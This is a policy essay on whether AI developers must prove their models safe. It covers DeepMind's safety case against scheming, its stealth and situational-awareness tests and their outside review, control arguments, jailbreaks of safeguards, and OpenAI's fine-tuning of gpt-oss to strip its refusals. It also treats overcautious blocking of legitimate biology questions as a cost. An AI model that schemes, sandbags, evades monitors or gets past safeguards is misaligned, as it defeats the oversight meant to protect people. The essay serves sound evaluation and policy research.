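A set of tasks can also support one claim about harm but not another. DeepMind treated poor results on its older hacking challenges as enough to rule out that a model could carry out whole cyberattacks by itself, but not that it could make human attackers much more efficient, since it might speed up stages of an attack that the challenges left out. DeepMind therefore added 48 challenges covering reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hard ones and reached DeepMind's alert threshold for making attackers more efficient, but not the level DeepMind considers critical.

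According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, so these had become too easy to show that the model was safe. On a second version of the benchmark, it solved none of 13 challenges from start to finish, and DeepMind again concluded that it was below the critical level. But even if those 13 are a fair sample, they are too few to show much, because the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 21% on similar challenges.

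The gap between test results and actual harm may be wider in biology, where success depends partly on practical skill that is hard to put into words. Google DeepMind calls model evaluations in that field "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm". It considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices as well as its own question sets.

### Making developers state their assumptions

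In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators not accept negative results until the developer has published and justified each assumption behind them. They name three such assumptions for an existing model, and think developers have a much better chance of justifying them for misuse by people than for harm by a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
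|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered all the relevant threat routes | Developers may be able to justify it | Substantially harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail the dangerous task | Potentially justifiable, with enough expertise in the field | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
| Testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately | May be justifiable if testers have more access than users do | Currently unclear |

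A developer that uses today's tests to make claims about its next model must make seven assumptions. Three extend the assumptions in the table to future threats and to precursor abilities, the milder ones that the developer treats as warnings. The other four are that a dangerous ability cannot appear without its precursors, that the gap between precursor and danger is large enough to allow a response, that the developer is tracking everything that makes models more capable, and that its forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think tracking what makes models more capable may be feasible. They think nobody can currently justify the assumptions about precursors and the gap rigorously, and that forecasters have no track record.

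Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers could keep details private if publishing them would help attackers. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, regulators could stop further development and some deployments. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

Under this proposal, the 520 failures would be evidence only about the tasks themselves until the developer had defended its list of threat routes and its choice of tasks. The rule would nearly ban any model that might plausibly cause catastrophic harm by itself, given that Barnett and Thiergart can't see how anyone would justify two of the three assumptions. They still want developers to run the tests, because the results are useful even when they don't establish safety.

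### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Six outside reviewers examined the case over three months, each working about one day a week, and published their findings in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

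DeepMind considered three ways a scheming model might do severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and steering people into bad decisions. It argued that all three require two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out relevant facts about its own circumstances and use them. If both are necessary, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them.

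DeepMind set a high bar for stealth by comparing AI with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill to succeed.

DeepMind built five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, provided an overseer doesn't catch it. In a typical awareness test, the model has to identify and change a setting that limits it, such as a swear-word filter that prevents it from writing an angry email.

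Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 awareness tests. It failed all 50 attempts on each of eight awareness tests. Its best result was 42%, on a test that required it to give itself access to a disabled tool. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, the model could succeed dozens of times if company staff gave it a thousand similar opportunities.

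DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Gemini 3 Pro had similar results in November 2025, passing one of four stealth tests and three of 11 awareness tests. So the forecast was reasonably accurate, at least by DeepMind's own tests.

DeepMind itself listed many weaknesses. A model might need little stealth if it had some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that people cannot follow. It might act faster than its overseers or get more chances to do harm than an employee would. Staff might check AI-written code less carefully than human-written code, especially in large volumes, and a company has financial reasons to spend less on oversight. The tests might be too hard or too specialised, so a model could fail them and still be able to sabotage real work. DeepMind also accepted that its results could underestimate a model's abilities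 if the model was sandbagging or would do better with improved supporting software, and that its comparisons with people were few and noisy.

### What the reviewers concluded

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of a developer assessing its own product. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that outside experts prepare a "risk case" for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They take the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

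The reviewers' first difficulty was working out what DeepMind had claimed. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also had not specified whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products used by billions of people.

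The reviewers then looked for cases in which people caused great damage under ordinary oversight without being exceptionally stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change, and the normal checks failed to stop it.

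These examples show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, which weakens DeepMind's comparison with employees. They don't show how much stealth a scheming model would need, because both were accidents, and someone who wanted to cause the same damage on purpose would have to make the change look innocent. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers also cite a more relevant case, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. It is hard to say whether that trader had "top human-level" stealth, because DeepMind did not define the term precisely.

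The damage could also come from outside the model. A company might run Gemini with a memory of past sessions, access to internal tools, and instructions that describe how staff monitor it. This would give the model some of the information that DeepMind's tests required it to find for itself. Software that links many small actions could also produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious. The reviewers divided such a deployment into 11 components and judged that DeepMind had essentially tested only one, the language model.

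They were also unimpressed by the number of tests. Nine of the 11 awareness tests depend on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could fail them through poor persistence or clumsy use of tools, even if it understood its situation. The stealth tests varied more in what they showed:

| Stealth test | Gemini 2.5 Pro's success | Reviewers' assessment |
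|---|---|---|
| Covering its tracks after a forbidden action | Low | Useful evidence that the model lacks stealth |
| Wording banned content so that a monitor misses it | Low | Useful evidence that the model lacks stealth |
| Breaking rules to resolve more support tickets | Low | Limited, because poor planning would give the same result |
| Oversight pattern | About 35%, similar to people | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
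| Pushing a person towards a bad decision | About 44%, similar to people | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and more a test of persuasion |

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and for the matching claim about awareness. They found only "weak" support for the claims that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment. They did not quantify these judgements because the tests overlap and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

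The reviewers' broadest objection would apply to any developer. They argue that tests that observe only what a model does cannot, on their own, provide enough assurance for a decision where failure could be catastrophic. They cite the standard of about one failure in a billion, which aviation regulators do not try to establish by testing alone. That standard is severe for a company's internal use of a chatbot, but establishing even a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, far more than 16 overlapping tests can supply. The reviewers would also want evidence about the company, including how it controls changes to the model, whether anyone could tamper with the tests, and who has the authority to stop a release.

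How much this damages DeepMind depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it as the basis for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. In a later document, Google DeepMind described this approach to misalignment as nascent and said it had set no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk to accept. Yet in the same document it listed the test results alongside those for other dangers and reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

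DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began, and it could also comment on a draft. The reviewers understood from the clarification that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

The reviewers called DeepMind's case "unusually explicit" about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its possible flaws, and they praised the decision to publish the tests. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. Few outsiders could have made such specific criticisms if DeepMind had only announced that its model passed.

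### Dropping the inability argument

Two of the reviewers, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, tried with a new team to use DeepMind's case in a follow-up (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, August 2026). They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to help write the robots' software. RobotCorp's safety team hoped to rely on DeepMind's argument that the model could not do severe harm by scheming.

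DeepMind's argument was little use to RobotCorp because it assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. The reviewers had also taken severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument. In the diamond analogy, DeepMind had shown at most that the robber was not skilled enough to get past Google's guards. A true inability argument, which assumes nothing about oversight, would be very useful to customers, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop being viable for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in the attack on Hugging Face.

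RobotCorp's safety case has three supports. The first is DeepMind's argument, which the team kept but expects to remove from any future version. The second is a set of physical limits on the robots that software cannot override. The third is a series of checks on the agent's code, including independent reviewers and a search for harmful behaviour spread across several changes. Many objections that would defeat an inability argument weaken this design less, because it assumes that the model might try to cause harm.

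Control arguments also need evidence, and RobotCorp had almost none. Its safety case described trials for the code checks, such as planting harmful changes and counting how many the checks caught, but the team had not run them. As a result, the decision before RobotCorp's chief executive changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

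## What developers did when tests could not rule out a danger

Anthropic and OpenAI released their earlier models after judging that the models fell below a danger threshold for biological weapons. In 2025, both companies had models that they could not confidently place below that threshold, and they released those models with stronger safeguards.

### Models that developers cleared

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024 and summed up its tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one sentence, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get without it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* objects that Meta did not say whether it had tested the model with or without its safeguards. This matters because users can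 remove an open-weight model's refusals.

Meta's cybersecurity study described some tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, and refusals can make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and reported whether they crossed set thresholds, but not how often they still refused.

In early 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the company's stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but said that a model in the near future might well need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections then, before it had a model that required them.

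### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, if the model had reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Without adequate evidence, it could still release the model, but only with ASL-3 protections.

The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with a basic scientific or technical education make a weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes trials that measured how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, as well as probing by experts, long virology tasks and sets of knowledge questions. Anthropic later wrote that, because Opus 4 did better than earlier models, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could give such help.

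When Anthropic announced the release of Opus 4, it said it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied stricter safeguards as if the model had. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". The company said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

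The release still depended on a negative finding, because Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed protections stricter than ASL-3. If that finding had been wrong, the ASL-3 protections might have been too weak.

Those protections had a narrow purpose. Classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, blocked help with long weapons projects. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many requests. It did not try to stop every jailbreak or withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, protected the model's weights from theft. The weights are a very large file, so stealing them would take either a long time or an unusual amount of bandwidth, which the company could detect.

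### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's policy required strong safeguards for any model with "High" biological capability, the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose to treat it as High as a precaution.

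Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous or that it was harmless. Under a law that made the government prove danger, both could have released their models without the extra safeguards. A strict rule that required proof that a model lacked dangerous capabilities would have kept both models off the market. The companies instead released their models with the safeguards, and so took on the task of showing that the safeguards worked.

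### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI could not take that course with gpt-oss, two open-weight models it published on 5 August 2025. It had to estimate the most harm someone could do with the models after removing their safeguards.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it not to refuse, then used reinforcement learning to improve it in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model search the web, while the cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

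The retrained gpt-oss performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any special training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

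This is much stronger evidence than Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1, because OpenAI tested the model after training it as an attacker might, using more computation and expertise than most attackers have. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3.

The comparison with other open models measures how much one release adds to what attackers already have. Several companies could each add a little, and together make the best open model far more dangerous than when they started. OpenAI's estimate also reflected the training methods of August 2025, but copies of gpt-oss will remain available as those methods improve.

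METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures and a new test of that skill, with questions the model could not have seen in training. The reviewers checked the study's design but did not repeat the training.

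### Biology results in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how hard CB-1 is to judge even when a model does well. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic set a level in advance for each automated test at which it would consider the result notable:

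| Test related to CB-1 | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Getting DNA designs past the screening of orders | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1, and treated it as having done so. It gave little weight to the poor result on the third test because it doubts that the automatic scores show whether a design would work. It plans to drop that test. It was also cautious about the good results. The laboratory trial with 153 novices supports this caution, since AI helped the participants much less than experts had predicted.

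For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on experts who work with the model. It asked them to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, planned a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the non-experts', and the best non-expert plan beat one of the expert plans on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

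Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. These observations are better evidence than failure alone, because they give a reason for it. But most participants had used an earlier version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic says some of the weaknesses may be worse in that version. If so, the exercises could have understated what someone might do with the finished model after getting past its safeguards.

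The judgement about the previous model, Mythos 5, had also been close. Anthropic concluded that it was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, again reports CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The argument that Opus 5.5 is therefore also below CB-2 assumes that those weaknesses still prevent the model from replacing an expert, and that attackers have not found ways to compensate for them.

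Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, 16 experts used the model on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. In another, on a problem involving rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. But the model still overstated how original its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem.

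Mowshowitz doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. He thinks this one small improvement is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but he compares the series of small improvements to the slow boiling of a frog. If each new model had a 3% chance of crossing CB-2 unnoticed, the chance that at least one of five had done so would be about 14%, even though each decision would have looked safe when the company made it.

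### How the duty to rule out danger has changed

Anthropic's 2025 policy also limited when the company had to look for evidence. Anthropic did not have to repeat its full evaluations for Claude Opus 4.1, because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. To qualify, Opus 4.1 would have had to score on automated tests in the relevant fields as if it had been developed with at least four times as much effective computation as Opus 4. Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods would also have required new evaluations. Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 anyway.

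Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Where Anthropic already has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold.

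This makes sense for CB-1, since another month of testing would not change which safeguards the company uses, but the finding still matters for CB-2. Anthropic was uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold, and under the 2025 wording it would have had to ask whether the model was far enough below. It dealt with the uncertainty partly by restricting access to dual-use biology research, as it had for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes an update to the threshold for novel weapons. When a company revises a threshold between models, outsiders have to check whether two findings of "not crossed" refer to the same standard.

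Developers can still justify releasing smaller models on the grounds that the models lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 could give would-be weapon makers only limited help, though it is uncertain how limited.

### Testing the safeguards

Once a developer accepts that a model may be dangerous, its case for release depends on the safeguards. Testers try to get past them, and the best result they can report is that they found no serious weakness. This is another negative result, so the developer again has to show that the testers would have found a serious weakness if one existed.

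Suppose a skilled person finds a universal jailbreak about once in every 10,000 hours of trying. Testers who spend 1,000 hours have a 90% chance of finding nothing. If people outside the company then spend 50,000 hours trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. One success can be enough to let many people bypass the safeguards, because the person who finds the jailbreak can share it.

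The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards before its release, and OpenAI then worked to fix them. The fixes made the system safer, but they could not prove that no other universal jailbreaks remained. Anthropic expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks for Opus 4, and planned to train its classifiers on examples resembling each one. To learn how far to trust a test that finds no problems, a developer could deliberately weaken a safeguard as a positive control and see how often its testers notice.

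Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5. This statement covers only the model's cybersecurity safeguards, not biology, and testers may have found less serious jailbreaks. The company also temporarily set those safeguards to block more than necessary, as a margin against jailbreaks.

Such margins block legitimate users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because people who want to cause harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the newly allowed requests may be harmless, but a clean test of the old safeguards cannot show that, because the testers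 never saw how the model would answer requests that those safeguards blocked.

### Why both sets of results are needed

If a model fails a test with its safeguards on, evaluators can't tell whether it was unable to answer or refused. A test with safeguards off doesn't show what ordinary users can get from the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with four models. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions they would answer, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

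| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

To a regulator who looked only at compliance, o1 would seem as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 knew much more chemistry and so would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights or found a jailbreak. Judging by knowledge alone would make o1 seem no safer than GPT-4o, which complied far more often. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but stress that they chose these only to illustrate the method. They also lacked access to versions of the models without safeguards.

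Tests with and without safeguards support different kinds of release. If a model shows no dangerous ability with its safeguards off, and testers tried hard enough to draw it out, publishing the weights may be acceptable even if the model refuses nothing. If the model has the ability but reliably refuses dangerous requests, the developer may be able to offer it through its own servers, provided that nobody can steal the weights or train the refusals away. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, but had reported results only for the version with safeguards.

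Some safeguards are part of the model, and others, such as classifiers, run alongside it. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Its safety in those uses therefore depends more on the extra safeguards, and a regulator who saw only tests of the complete product might not realise this.

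Developers can also vary access by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2. Tests of Fable's biology safeguards do not show that Mythos is safe to offer. For Mythos, the company also needs evidence that its applicant checks would keep dangerous users out.

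### Watching the safeguards after release

Developers can change a safeguard without releasing a new model, so the results they publish at launch may go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes an attempt to track such changes using BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts. The prompts fall into three groups: topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and harmless topics that should be open to everyone. SecureBio now regularly gives the prompts to models from ten developers.

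Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That made the model more useful, but a similar change in its answers to hazardous prompts would matter to a regulator, and the launch documents would not show it. Repeating the same prompts over time can reveal a weakened safeguard, but it does not test for new jailbreaks.

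Anthropic pays outsiders who report weaknesses and scans past conversations for signs of misuse. Scanning is more likely to catch a biological weapons project than a single harmful conversation, because the project would probably take many conversations. A monitor that catches 5% of harmful conversations has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50, assuming its chance of catching each one is independent of the others. But someone who has found a reliable disguise might get all 50 past it.

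A month without detected misuse is therefore another negative result. Anthropic judges that its classifiers, access controls, monitoring and security together keep the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of weapons "low, but still not negligible".

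## The dispute over who must prove what

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much evidence they needed before releasing those models. People who want governments to set the rule disagree about what it should require. Some would make developers prove safety with more evidence than tests that find no problems. Others would accept such tests for weak models, oppose any general duty to prove safety, or use tests only to decide which safeguards a model needs.

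### The case for making developers prove safety

In 2023, some people interested in AI evaluations thought companies should be free to release a model unless outside testers could find something wrong with it. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, called this approach "the wrong norm to adopt and a dangerous precedent to set". It argued that wrongly releasing a model could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, whereas wrongly delaying one would postpone the benefits of safe AI by years or decades. It also argued that tests might never become good enough to detect nearly all the dangers. The post accepted that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but considered it "extremely risky to gamble on this position".

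The post also makes an argument that does not depend on any view about catastrophe. Developers have more money, expertise and access to models than independent auditors do. A developer can gain by giving auditors little time or access if they have to find the danger, but it loses by withholding evidence if it has to supply that evidence itself.

*Affirmative safety* turns the idea into a scheme that a regulator could run. The regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm, and developers would have to show that their risk was below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It does not specify what period the limits cover. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 100,000 risk every year, their combined risk over a decade would be about 1 in 1,000.

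Under this scheme, the hacking model's 520 failures would be behavioural evidence, which comes from observing what a model does. The developer could add evidence about the model's internal workings and its training. It might also have to show that it has good security, a strong safety culture and a plan for emergencies.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that more testing would not prove a model safe as long as testers judge ability by observed behaviour. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in a user's prompt. Testers cannot fine-tune a model to reveal a type of attack that no human has discovered, because they have no examples to train it on. Even when the concern is misuse by people, testers may draw more out of a model than attackers only because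 they have versions that don't refuse requests, and they lose that advantage if someone steals the weights.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken". The developer must act immediately on a positive result but cannot conclude from a negative one that waiting is safe.

Others have made similar demands more recently. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for testing earlier than release, since a company's own use of a model can be dangerous and thieves can steal its weights. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's in an October 2026 interview. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton does not expect AI development to stop and thinks its value in science,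 medicine and education is too great to give up. He wants to change who has to prove that AI is safe.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

A reader of the 2023 post replied that a duty to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would, if taken literally, ban all AI development, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. The reader argued that the duty would make sense if people already knew which kinds of model were safe and developers only had to show that they had built one. The reader thought that officials who enforced the duty less literally might accept something with little connection to safety, such as a submission thousands of pages long, which only large companies could afford, or proof that a model never uses a racial slur.

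Supporters concede part of this. A footnote to the post says that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would be enough. It suggests requiring developers to fully or almost fully understand how a model makes decisions as one possible criterion, and recommends caution until companies can prove their models are safe. Barnett and Thiergart write that "we do not have an adequate answer" to what should be done instead of relying on evaluations.

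Another reader preferred to speak of a burden of evidence. This reader expected that developers would in practice meet that burden by reporting how much effort they had put into attacking the model without finding a problem. Accepting such reports would avoid a ban, but they are the kind of negative result that the post had rejected.

The difficulty also depends on what the developer has to prove. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, says developers should prove that their systems are trustworthy and perform as claimed. It quotes three advocacy groups that go further and say companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful", a standard that the hacking model's 520 failures could not meet.

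Requiring "adequate" evidence avoids the objection that it amounts to a ban only if the regulator says how much is adequate and some models can meet the standard. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and the developer is 95% confident that its model lacks the ability to cause one. If the model does have the ability, the chance that it causes a catastrophe must then be no more than 1 in 5,000. A model's failure at hacking tasks cannot show that the chance is this low. Evidence about safeguards, monitoring and the number of likely attackers might, although researchers who write safety cases expect such estimates to be badly calibrated with current methods.

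The objection therefore fails for weak models, whose developers can already offer good evidence, but it is nearly right about the most capable ones. A strict standard would in effect ban those models until safety research improves. Some people want that outcome. Cohen and colleagues would forbid sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on 4 December 2026, combines independent testing with an outright ban on the most dangerous systems. Lawmakers who want a ban would do better to propose one openly than to require a test they expect every developer to fail.

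### When clean tests could be enough

Researchers who design safety cases have more use for negative results. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong for models as limited as GPT-2, and Goemans and colleagues built a safety case template around a model's failure at hacking tasks. One argument for this approach is that declaring a product safe requires assumptions in every field. Toxicologists assume that a hundredfold margin covers the differences between rats and people. A developer that states its assumptions and leaves a margin for error gives critics specific claims to challenge and gives a weak model a way to pass.

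Barnett and Thiergart are closer to this position than their criticism of evaluations suggests. They recommend red lines, which are test results that would commit a developer to halt development until it can make a more principled case for safety. They want these lines to be much more conservative than reliable tests would require because current tests miss so much, and the extra caution serves as a safety margin.

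Barnett and Thiergart differ from the safety-case researchers over a model that tests well below the threshold. In a safety case, the developer could cite that result as its main reason for release. Barnett and Thiergart would not make evaluations "the main determinant of policy decisions", and would also want strong security, monitoring and auditors with the same access as the developer. Both sides would probably allow the release of a small model with a wide margin. They are more likely to disagree as models improve, because the margin shrinks and the assumptions behind the evaluations become harder to defend.

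Someone also has to judge whether the assumptions are good enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares detailed rules with broad principles. A rule that required 520 specified hacking tasks would be easy to enforce, but it could soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking by developers. The paper recommends that governments mostly start with broad principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and add more specific rules over time.

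This advice assumes that regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and urge governments to build up both quickly. Until governments do, regulators may struggle to reject a well-written safety case whose assumptions are wrong.

Critics of new regulation raise the same problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) puts the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and favors applying existing laws sector by sector as the default. Lorica thinks it could be practical to make companies evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough.

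### The cost of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, objects that it forbids the steps it recommends. He argues that it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. One of his examples is a drug regulator whose caution keeps a useful medicine from patients who need it.

Suppose a new AI model would save 1,000 lives a year through medical research but might cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. Delaying it for six months would mean 500 more deaths, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. A ten-year delay would mean 10,000 more deaths and would have to lower the probability by more than 1 in 100. The delay helps only if people use the time to gather evidence or build safeguards, or if the world becomes better prepared in other ways.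 If no evidence could ever satisfy the standard for release, the delay would never end and the number of deaths would keep growing.

The 2023 post treats releasing a dangerous model as a worse error than delaying a safe one, because a catastrophe would be permanent and far larger than the benefits lost to delay. Delay can also cause permanent harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. But a regulator can end a mistaken delay when better evidence arrives, and cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. The case for treating the errors differently is weaker when the developer can still withdraw the model.

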